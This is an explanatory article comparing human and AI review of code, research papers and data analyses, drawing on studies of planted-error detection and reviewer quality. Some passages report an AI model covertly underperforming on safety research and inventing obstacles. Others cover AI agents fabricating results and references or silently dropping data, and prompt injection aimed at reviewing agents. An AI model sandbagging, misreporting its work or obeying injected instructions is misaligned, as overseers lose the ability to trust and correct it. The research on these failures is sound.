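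Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, according to Monperrus's paper, while an agent's review costs a few dollars. Whether the human hours are worthwhile depends on how many serious errors people would still find after a good agent has reviewed the same change. Monperrus says that the crossover "has already been reached" but does not estimate how many such errors remain. The paper also calls agents' reviews deterministic, although a model can catch a bug in one run and miss it in the next, as Claude did with one of Zietsman's bugs.

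Monperrus's main answer to the objection that an agent may silently approve a defect is to require several independent agents to agree. In CRBugBench, however, additional reviewers helped very little, even when they were different models. Others object that only people can judge a system's architecture. Monperrus replies that reviewers of individual changes seldom do so anyway, and that architecture is better judged in design documents and separate reviews. This is a good answer for large decisions, but small ones like the copied tax rate rarely reach a design document. Monperrus also admits that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the reviewing agent in the code under review.

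The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code where a named person must be accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Many supporters of human review would accept that list, so the remaining disagreement is about who decides whether a change falls into one of these categories.

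Monperrus would involve a person when an agent reports uncertainty or when a change crosses a set risk threshold. The first trigger fails when the expert has relevant knowledge that the agent lacks. In Zietsman's experiment, for example, Claude presented the swapped fuel reserves as correct. An agent with no information about the bank's late confirmations has no reason to report uncertainty about deleting a two-day wait.

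A threshold that people set in advance works better, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows. The gym could require the developer's approval for any change to the code that charges cards and the accountant's approval for any change to how the program calculates an invoice. Agents could approve the rest. Deleting the wait would then need approval from the one person who remembers why it was there.

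## Experts and AI models checking research papers and analyses

Reviewers of research papers usually have less to work with than reviewers of code changes. They have no test suite to run, and most read the manuscript without opening the data or code behind it. If the gym's manager asked a statistician to read the report on last winter's discount, the statistician would know to ask which members had received it. But if the agent had dropped 300 members with incomplete records before running the regression, without saying so, the statistician couldn't tell from the two-page report.

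### How many planted errors journal reviewers find

Long before language models existed, medical editors measured the recall of expert reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In a 1998 trial published in *JAMA*, Godlee et al. added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight, a recall of 25 per cent. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to this number.

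A larger trial at the *BMJ* gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the work of 607 reviewers who were sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, they found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 per cent of the major errors in each.

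*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial in which two of three groups of reviewers took a short training course, either from a self-taught package or in person, before reviewing a second paper. The trained groups then found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. The benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and finds no effect on the quality of reviews, though their results varied widely. Adding a statistical reviewer did improve manuscripts, perhaps because a statistician has knowledge that a short course can't teach.

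Deliberate omission can't explain most of the errors missing from reviewers' reports at the *BMJ*. A reviewer who sees that a trial assigned patients to treatments in a biased way already has a reason to reject the paper, and may not bother to list its smaller faults. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and less than 40 per cent of them mentioned the biased assignment, the error that reviewers caught most often.

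Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. Three reviewers who each found 30 per cent of the errors would together find about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³) if their misses were independent, and probably less in practice. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

### The same test for AI reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The errors came from a list of 62 types, including faulty statistics, unjustified causal claims and measures that don't capture what they should. The models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so the final set also included deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their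 main outcome. A language model then judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors.

| System | Tested in 2026 | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | June | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
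| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 | subscription |

All the systems together caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from combining different systems, and Refine.ink added the most to the best single model. This gain looks much larger than the one for code in CRBugBench, where three different models barely improved on one. Part of the reason may be that CRBugBench had an agent merge the reviews into a short list, while Litvak counted an error as caught if it appeared anywhere in the reviews. The eleven set-ups in Litvak's full ranking together wrote 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, and an author using all of them would have to sort the real problems from the rest.

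GPT-5.5 wrote about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors. Some of the other comments presumably describe real faults that were already in the papers. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how long it would take to separate them from the correct comments.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. If the eleven set-ups had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing an average error would have been about one in 6,500. That all eleven missed seven of the hundred errors is therefore strong evidence that they tended to miss the same ones. For one of the seven, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure and exclusion. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only those that worked.

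People also have trouble noticing omissions. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites an earlier study of clinical trials in which journal reviewers missed more omissions than they detected. A list of what a paper should report helps. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained early-career researchers with a checklist tool spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did.

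GPT-5.5's 71 per cent is not directly comparable with the medical reviewers' 25 to 33 per cent, because no person reviewed Litvak's papers and the errors were of different kinds. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial also spent about two hours on a manuscript and were advising an editor, not compiling a complete list of faults. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the matching. The best score is still plausible, since Litvak cites a similar test on papers from eight subject areas in which the best system found 71.6 per cent of the errors. All these models have newer successors, which may do better.

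### Scientists grade human and AI criticisms

Tests with planted errors measure recall, but someone has to judge each criticism to find out whether it is any good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield. The criticisms came from the journals' official reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all released in late 2025. Working as agents, the models could read the manuscript, its supplementary files and any submitted code, and could search the web except for the journal's own site.

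The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those rated above 0, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Enough evidence | All three |
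|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. GPT-5.2's advantage over the best human in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models scored about the same as the best human. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review as a whole to be at least as good as the best human review in 48.6 per cent of cases.

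Kim and colleagues gave the AI reviewers one advantage by limiting them to five criticisms per paper and telling them to support each with quotations. Human reviewers wrote 8.8 criticisms on average, including small corrections that lowered their scores. In absolute numbers, the best human reviewers received full marks 544 times and GPT-5.2 259 times. Significance is also partly a matter of opinion. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8 per cent of the time, but on its significance only 59.9 per cent.

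### New points and shared points

Twenty-six per cent of the AI criticisms were points that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 81.8 per cent of these new points correct and gave 48.1 per cent full marks, so about one AI criticism in eight was new and received full marks. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms each, so there was roughly one such point for every two reviews.

The AI reviewers missed more than they added. Together, the three raised only 46.3 per cent of the human reviewers' points, and 59.2 per cent of those that had earned full marks. They criticised the same part of the paper for 83 per cent of the human points, but often objected to something else there. Code reviewers in CRBugBench did much the same when they commented on the faulty file without identifying the bug.

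Human reviewers don't agree much with each other either. One human reviewer recovered 25.8 per cent of another's points, and a single AI reviewer recovered 27.1 per cent. Yet Kim and colleagues also report that about 3 per cent of criticisms match between two human reviewers, compared with 21 per cent between two AI reviewers.

The 3 per cent is compatible with the 25.8 per cent because it is a share of all possible pairs of points, not of one reviewer's points. Two human reviewers who make 8.8 points each produce 8.8 × 8.8, or about 77, possible pairs. If the second reviewer makes 25.8 per cent of the first one's points, they share about 2.3 points. If each shared point forms one matching pair, about 3 per cent of the 77 pairs match. In general, if a share *c* of one reviewer's points each match exactly one point in a list of *n*, the share of matching pairs is *c*/*n*. Longer lists therefore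 produce a lower percentage of matching pairs even when the reviewers agree just as much.

This also exaggerates the contrast with the AI reviewers, whose lists were shorter. Two AI reviews with 4.2 points each form about 18 pairs, and 21 per cent of those is 3.7 matches. At most 88 per cent of one model's points would then appear in the other's review, and fewer if some points match more than once. Measured by points, two AI reviewers overlap up to about three and a half times as much as two people, rather than seven times. These are rough calculations from averages, but even with the corrected overlap, a second AI reviewer of this generation would mostly have repeated the first.

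In a later automatic benchmark, Kim and colleagues had models rather than scientists grade the criticisms. When limited to five criticisms, GPT-5.4 raised 26.6 per cent of the best points made by humans. With a limit of fifteen, it raised 42.3 per cent without becoming less precise. The five-point limit in the main study therefore probably lowered the AI reviewers' recall.

### What each side notices

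The scientists also wrote comments on the AI reviews, and 392 of these described a particular strength or weakness. The most common praise, in 45 comments, was for rigour about statistics and methods, such as noticing that supposedly independent measurements were not independent. Another 28 comments praised the AI reviewers for reading the submitted code. For a paper on simulating electrons, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the algorithm and the code, and showed that a reader could not tell which version the researchers had run. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

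The most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewer lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The paper did lack that detail, but the scientist explained that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments described demands as too harsh or beyond the paper's scope.

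In 37 comments, the scientists objected that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper had an equation and several lines on that correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the amount of material, since an agent can lose details when it summarises earlier files to make room for new ones. Newer models may handle this better. The comments were about the AI reviews, so there is no comparable list of human reviewers' weaknesses, but some human reviewers no doubt also skip sections and then report them as missing.

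Experts therefore seem most useful for deciding whether a true observation matters in their field, and AI reviewers for laborious checks that experts could do but usually don't. Both advantages have exceptions. For example, the scientists praised the AI reviewers' technical knowledge of a subfield in 27 comments.

### Auditing papers that AI wrote

People submitted the papers in that study as their own work, but in *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined papers with no human author. Their system of agents chose topics, ran experiments and wrote 166 papers on AI research for about $1,120 each. Between 21 March and 12 April 2026, 55 volunteers, most of them probably doctoral students, submitted 282 valid reviews of 140 of these papers.

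Unlike most journal reviewers, the volunteers had each paper's code, experiment logs and raw results, and had to check the paper's claims against them. They flagged an integrity problem in 47 reviews, covering 39 of the 140 papers. Many other reviews described a similar problem but treated it as an ordinary weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the descriptions into types:

| Problem | Reviews that describe it | Of those, reviews with a formal flag |
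|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design, such as an unfair comparison | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictory numbers within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Invented methods or comparison systems | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented references | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |

A reader can find contradictory numbers in the text alone. But someone has to open the code to learn that it doesn't contain the method the paper describes, or the logs to learn that a reported result isn't in them. Before releasing a paper, FARS already automatically checked references and compared numbers with the experimental output, so those checks missed the confirmed cases.

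Tang and colleagues describe the human audit as reliable, but their data can't establish this. They did not plant errors or re-examine the papers that reviewers had passed, so nobody knows how many problems the reviewers missed. A third of the reviewed papers had only one reviewer. Reviewers also reported using a language model in 74.5 per cent of reviews, mostly to polish or summarise text, so the audit was not purely human. Tang and colleagues did not give the same code and logs to an AI reviewer. It might well have caught many of the same problems, since the agents in Kim and colleagues' study read code more readily than people did.

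Tang and colleagues compared volunteers' judgements of overall quality with those of an automated reviewer. The automated reviewer gave the FARS papers a mean score of 5.00 out of 10, while the volunteers gave them 3.23. The volunteers' main complaint was about the experiments. It appeared in 92.9 per cent of reviews, often because the experiments covered too few datasets to support the paper's conclusion.

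### Invented references

A simple database search is better than expert review at finding references to papers that do not exist. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had three to five experts review each paper it accepted in 2025. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, then searched for the references in 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff checked those that the software could not find. GPTZero reported 100 invented references in 53 papers.

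In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 fabricated citations by type. In 66 cases, the model had invented nearly everything. Another 27 mixed real details with false ones, such as one paper's real authors with a title they never wrote. A working link or identifier that led to an unrelated paper was the main fault in four cases and a secondary fault in 29. Such a link would reassure a reviewer who clicked on it without reading the title.

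Ansari argues that such combinations get past the shortcuts reviewers use to judge a reference. This may be true of the working links, but one invented reference listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and another listed "John Smith and Jane Doe". A simpler explanation for why reviewers missed many of the invented references is that nobody read the reference list closely.

The NeurIPS sample contains only invented references that passed review, so it cannot provide a detection rate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring one in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with the published journal versions, and estimate that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained and that reviewers, editors and authors had together removed only about 15 per cent.

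Zhao and colleagues also estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. They counted the references whose titles they could not find, then subtracted the number expected from the rate before language models came into wide use, when missing titles were usually due to formatting errors or obscure sources. This gives an estimated total but does not identify which references were invented.

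Reviewers may reject some of these papers for other reasons. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found suspicious references in a smaller share of accepted papers than of submissions at language-technology conferences. Zhao and colleagues found a much higher rate in manuscripts that moderators of the preprint server arXiv had rejected than in those they had accepted, although the moderators do not systematically check references.

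The best lookup tools find nearly all bad references, but they also flag many good ones. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had serious errors:

| Tool | Bad references flagged, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
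| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The false alarms come from badly extracted text, incomplete databases and small differences in how a reference is written. They would be a much bigger problem in ordinary papers, where bad references are rare. If 10 of 1,000 references were bad, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would flag nearly all 10, along with about 500 good ones, and its precision would fall to 2 per cent.

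People therefore have to check the flagged references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed only 30 as invented after a deliberately cautious manual check. Checkers have to compare titles, authors and links with the actual record, which takes patience but little knowledge of the subject.

An AI reviewer can check whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, which a database search can't do. *ScientistCrew* (2026) tested the AI auditors in an AI writing system by pointing some of a manuscript's citations at the wrong papers and widening some claims beyond their evidence, for instance by extending a result from one dataset to two. The auditors caught every planted error in each of three runs, with no false alarms on the untouched citations and two on the untouched claims. In both of those, the paper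 argued for an explanation without measuring it, so a careful colleague might have objected too. The result, from November 2026, is impressive, but the developers were testing their own product on errors they had chosen.

### Credit for earlier work

An accurate reference list can also leave out the work that matters most. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), the committee also said the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

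A proof checker does not compare a proof with earlier work, so it could not have raised that objection. An AI reviewer with access to the literature might have raised it, and the episode does not rule that out. But people who have worked on the problem can more easily judge how much a new proof owes to an older argument in different notation.

Most AI-written research will also get far less attention than a proof checked by five experts. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let agents work on optimisation and physical science for a few weeks, using ordinary subscriptions that cost $800 a month. The agents produced material for 45 possible papers, including 22 complete drafts. Agents running one company's model checked work from another's, and had found and corrected some major errors this way. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they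 had checked by September, but they estimate that reviewing everything would take months. They chose fields near their own work or their colleagues', so the estimate for an outsider would be longer.

### Poor effort and poor ideas

A model can produce worse research than it is capable of without stating anything false. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some AI safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks whose instructions presented the work either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap.

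This is a rare documented case in which people noticed behaviour that OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed. Such a fault is hard to catch because a failed attempt at a difficult task looks ordinary, and a reviewer who sees only the result cannot know that the same model would have done better under a different description. The staff's observations raised the suspicion, but measuring the gap required the matched tasks. The report gives no evidence that people would notice most such cases.

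The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The researchers would then at least have known that the work was incomplete.

Experts also judge which research proposals deserve time and money. Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI models on this in *TASTE* (August 2026), using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In 60 per cent of pairs, the best model chose the proposal that experts had preferred, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing.

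*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which newer models did no better than earlier ones. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. These results are surprisingly weak, because the same generation of models can prove theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades. The standard of comparison may partly explain the low scores. No program can confirm that one proposal is better than another, and the estimated human score suggests that people would disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs. A low score therefore shows that a model's preferences differ from the experts', but only the finished research could show whose were better.

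## Non-expert reviewers who follow an explicit procedure

A gym's marketing manager has to decide whether a report on last winter's discount is good enough to act on. She can't judge a regression, but she can check whether the numbers add up, whether the sources support the text and whether the conclusion answers her question. An explicit procedure is meant to help her find more problems by working through fixed steps and writing down each answer than she would by reading the report and waiting for something to look odd.

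### The steps

1. Restate the claim in one plain sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. Predict the result before looking at it, even if only roughly. People who have already seen an answer tend to find it reasonable.
3. Check totals, units and extreme cases. Do the groups add up to the whole? Is a figure per month or per year? What happens at zero?
4. Compare the work with a list of what it ought to contain.
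5. Trace each assertion to its source, such as a line of output, the raw data or a cited paper, and read the source.
6. Change one input and see whether the result responds as it should.
7. Work out the answer a second way, without using the first calculation, and compare the two.

### One flawed report

Suppose the agent's report contains this paragraph:

> Last winter, 1,200 members received a discount of £10 a month for three months, and 2,500 did not. Eight per cent of those with the discount cancelled, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The discount therefore prevented 48 cancellations and earned the gym £23,040 a year. Published research also finds that discounts reduce cancellations by a third.

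With it comes a spreadsheet in which the manager can type a different discount and read off the expected gain for next winter.

The arithmetic itself is correct. At a rate of 12 per cent, 144 of the 1,200 members would have cancelled. Only 96 did, and the other 48, paying £40 a month, bring in £23,040 a year.

The manager restates the claim as "we made more money with the discount than we would have made without it". That claim depends on costs as well as income, and her checklist has a line for costs, but the report leaves them out. Three months at £10 for 1,200 members cost up to £36,000, so the discount lost money on the report's own figures.

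Before opening the report, she guessed from memory that about 450 members had cancelled. The report's percentages imply 396. Her memory could be wrong, but the report's two groups, of 1,200 and 2,500 members, also add up to only 3,700, and the gym has 4,000. She sorts the membership list by leaving date and counts 450 cancellations, 54 of them among 300 members with incomplete records. The agent had left out all 300. When she includes them, 138 of the 1,400 members with the discount cancelled, as did 312 of the 2,600 without it. By the report's method, the discount therefore prevented 30 cancellations instead of the 48 reported.

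The "published research" is a real paper, but it is about mobile phone contracts. When she types a discount of zero into the spreadsheet, the expected gain stays at £23,040 because the agent entered that number instead of a formula.

The manager misses one error even after following all seven steps. Members had to ask for the discount at the front desk, so it went mostly to people who visit often, and those people seldom cancel anyway. The discount may not have prevented any cancellations. The manager designed the offer and knows who received it, but she doesn't know that the way members got the discount makes the comparison misleading. Her second count repeats the same comparison, so it doesn't reveal the error. She would have caught it if the checklist had included the question "How did people end up in each group?", but someone with statistical training would have had to add that question.

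Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed a real error that takes such knowledge to detect. They gave 20 professionals, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions made clear that the data did not record who had left. Without further guidance, the agent makes up a label for employees likely to leave, based on facts such as how much they work after hours, and then "predicts" that label from the same facts. The resulting model is about 90 per cent accurate or better, but this figure does not measure how well it predicts real resignations.

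Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted work with this circular design. Two experts noticed the circularity in their own models, and no novice did. The novices' work looked more finished, though. Two designers submitted complete analyses without realising that the data lacked the crucial label. Expertise didn't help people who left everything to the agent, and three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding what they had built. The AI model that helped grade the work sometimes missed the circularity too. A novice who had written down a guess beforehand might have become suspicious of 90 per cent accuracy, but only if they had some idea of how predictable resignations are.

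### Changing one input

In a perturbation test, such as typing a discount of zero into a spreadsheet, the reviewer records a result, predicts how it should change, alters one input, runs the program again and compares the new result with the prediction. The reviewer then restores that input before altering another, because the effects of two simultaneous changes can cancel out.

The best changes to the input are those whose effect a reviewer can predict without knowing how the program works. Doubling every fee and every discount should double the total of all invoices. Listing the members in a different order should change nothing, and removing one member should lower the total by exactly that member's invoice. If a result stays the same when it should change, the program may be ignoring the input or using a number that the agent typed in.

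The prediction should include the size of the change as well as its direction. In the faulty invoice program, which subtracts the discount after tax instead of before, raising the discount from 0 to 10 lowers the invoice from 48 to 38. The invoice falls, as it should, so the manager will notice the error only if she has worked out beforehand that the new total should be 36. She can do this because her own requirements include the rule.

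Running the program also spares non-experts from working out by hand what the code does, which beginners find very hard. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had taken one programming course. Each student read descriptions of five short functions and predicted what a correct version of each would return for three inputs. The student then read code written by Code Llama, now a very old model, and predicted what that code would return.

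The students got all three outputs right in 59.3 per cent of tasks when working from the description, but in only 32.5 per cent when working from the code. They did worse when the code contained a bug. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same answer for the code as for the description, although the code returned something else. They seem to have assumed that the code matched the description, even though the researchers had reminded them that it might contain bugs. They couldn't run the code, which would have shown them the difference immediately. Experience doesn't fully prevent such mistakes, since programmers also missed about half of the wrong assertions in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues.

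### Business professionals looking for flaws

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people much like the gym's manager. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science read eight AI-written analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical TV company. They saw plain-English explanations of the methods and results, but not the code. Virk and Liu had checked these explanations against the code and corrected them where necessary.

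The participants had good reason to be critical. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. The three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Everyone also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings.

The ten participants did not find any flaw consistently. Often only one of them noticed a given flaw, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to find the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales. It considered only values within their past ranges, so it never tried spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Nobody objected, although noticing this requires no knowledge of statistics. Most participants also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year,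 although it is basic marketing knowledge that sales can depend on the season.

A lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain these misses. Of the 79 flaws that participants identified, 72.2 per cent involved technical content, while 40.7 per cent could be found without technical or marketing knowledge (some flaws fit both descriptions). Virk and Liu think participants struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting.

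Participants noticed stated errors, such as faulty logic, more often than omissions. For example, when the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, no participant named a variable it should have included. AI reviewers have similar trouble, and every system in Litvak's test struggled with the planted omissions.

In a second survey, 18 new participants read new AI-written answers to the same tasks, laid out in clearly separated steps. Half of the answers also listed two alternatives for each step. One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw the steps without alternatives noticed this, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of the nine who also saw alternatives noticed.

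This was the only flaw for which the layout alone made a substantial difference. With such small groups, a gap as wide as 8 of 9 versus 5 of 10 would arise by chance about one time in seven, and the chance of seeing at least one such gap rises with the number of flaws compared. The alternatives had mixed effects. On four tasks, the people who saw them found the most flaws, but these flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Seeing the alternatives may have just made people think harder.

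Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote the analyses, and a current model would make fewer and probably subtler mistakes. Participants also could not rerun the analysis or change an input, which is a more important limitation for judging the procedure. The study therefore shows how much motivated people miss when they read carefully, but provides little evidence about perturbation tests or independent recalculation.

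### How scientists check AI-written code

Scientists who program can usually run the code, and for many of them this is the main check. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts, collected in summer 2025, in which researchers each described one recent task and how they had judged the AI's output. The researchers are experts in their own subjects, but few are professional software engineers.

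| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparison with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |
| Calculation by hand | 1.2% |

"Running the code" can mean anything from seeing no error message to carefully comparing results. Some researchers came close to the procedure above. One made two small mock data files whose right answers were easy to work out. Another tried the code on a small dataset with a known regression result, and a third ran one model without the AI's function and checked that the results matched. But 31 of the 88 people who had used AI for debugging mentioned no check except running the code. One researcher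 admitted to reading less and less of the code as a project grew more complicated.

Researchers who reported more kinds of checks were no more confident in their evaluation than those who reported fewer. Their confidence was more closely related to their trust in the tool, which for most of them was ChatGPT, and in their own ability to do the task. A colleague who says "I'm sure it's right" may therefore be expressing trust in the tool, so it is better to ask what they checked.

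The percentages probably understate what people did, because they count only what respondents chose to mention about one remembered task. More than a quarter said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly use unit tests, which are automated tests of small pieces of code.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 US adults conducted in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered the question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. The survey did not measure how well they checked.

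### Errors only the user can recognise

Users sometimes discover an error just by using the program, because they know what they wanted. In a 2026 article for O'Reilly, a programmer describes asking Claude Code for an app that would show when to leave home for the bus. The agent built it in about two minutes but chose the wrong stop, so the app accurately predicted the wait for a bus going in the opposite direction.

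The programmer argues that no AI reviewer could find this error from the code alone. That is true as long as nothing in the code reveals the destination. One written sentence naming the direction would have given a reviewer something to check the code against. The programmer promotes a tool that derives such requirements, and so has an interest in making this point.

This error was an escape, because the programmer noticed it only in the street. Looking up one departure on the transport authority's own site, the last step of the procedure, would have caught it earlier. The gym's manager can use the same step to check the invoices for August, when the gyms are shut for a week. If she works out what one member should pay before opening the sample invoices, she will probably notice the missing reduction before 4,000 invoices go out.

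### Checklists and research guides

Experiments on whether checklists help students find faults in code have given conflicting results. *Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems than those without one, and raised half as many false alarms. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers with a checklist found about 35 per cent of the defects and those without one about 43 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also cites an earlier experiment on software requirements in which checklists made reviewers no more effective. A checklist's value presumably depends on what is on it. The early-career researchers who successfully used a checklist to spot inadequate reporting in papers had been trained, and their checklist listed specific items that a paper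 must contain.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of written checking instructions for non-experts working with AI output. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a prioritised list of points to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

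The list didn't help. People who had it answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly, and people without it 74 per cent. Accepting every AI answer would have scored 75 per cent. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms a few minor points may come to trust the conclusion, even though the error lies elsewhere in the answer.

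Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, though two others did very badly.

The lists were not very good, which limits what the experiment shows about procedures in general. GPT-4 wrote them, and experts judged that only about half of the high-priority points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The lists also didn't include steps such as checking totals or changing an input, which would make little sense for a question about contract law.

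An earlier experiment by the same team suggests one way to counter confirmation bias. In it, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5, and half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the second experiment did not test it again.

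### Lay judges with AI help

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Their majority vote was right 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for an AI fact-checker built at Google DeepMind. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the fact-checker 60.5 per cent.

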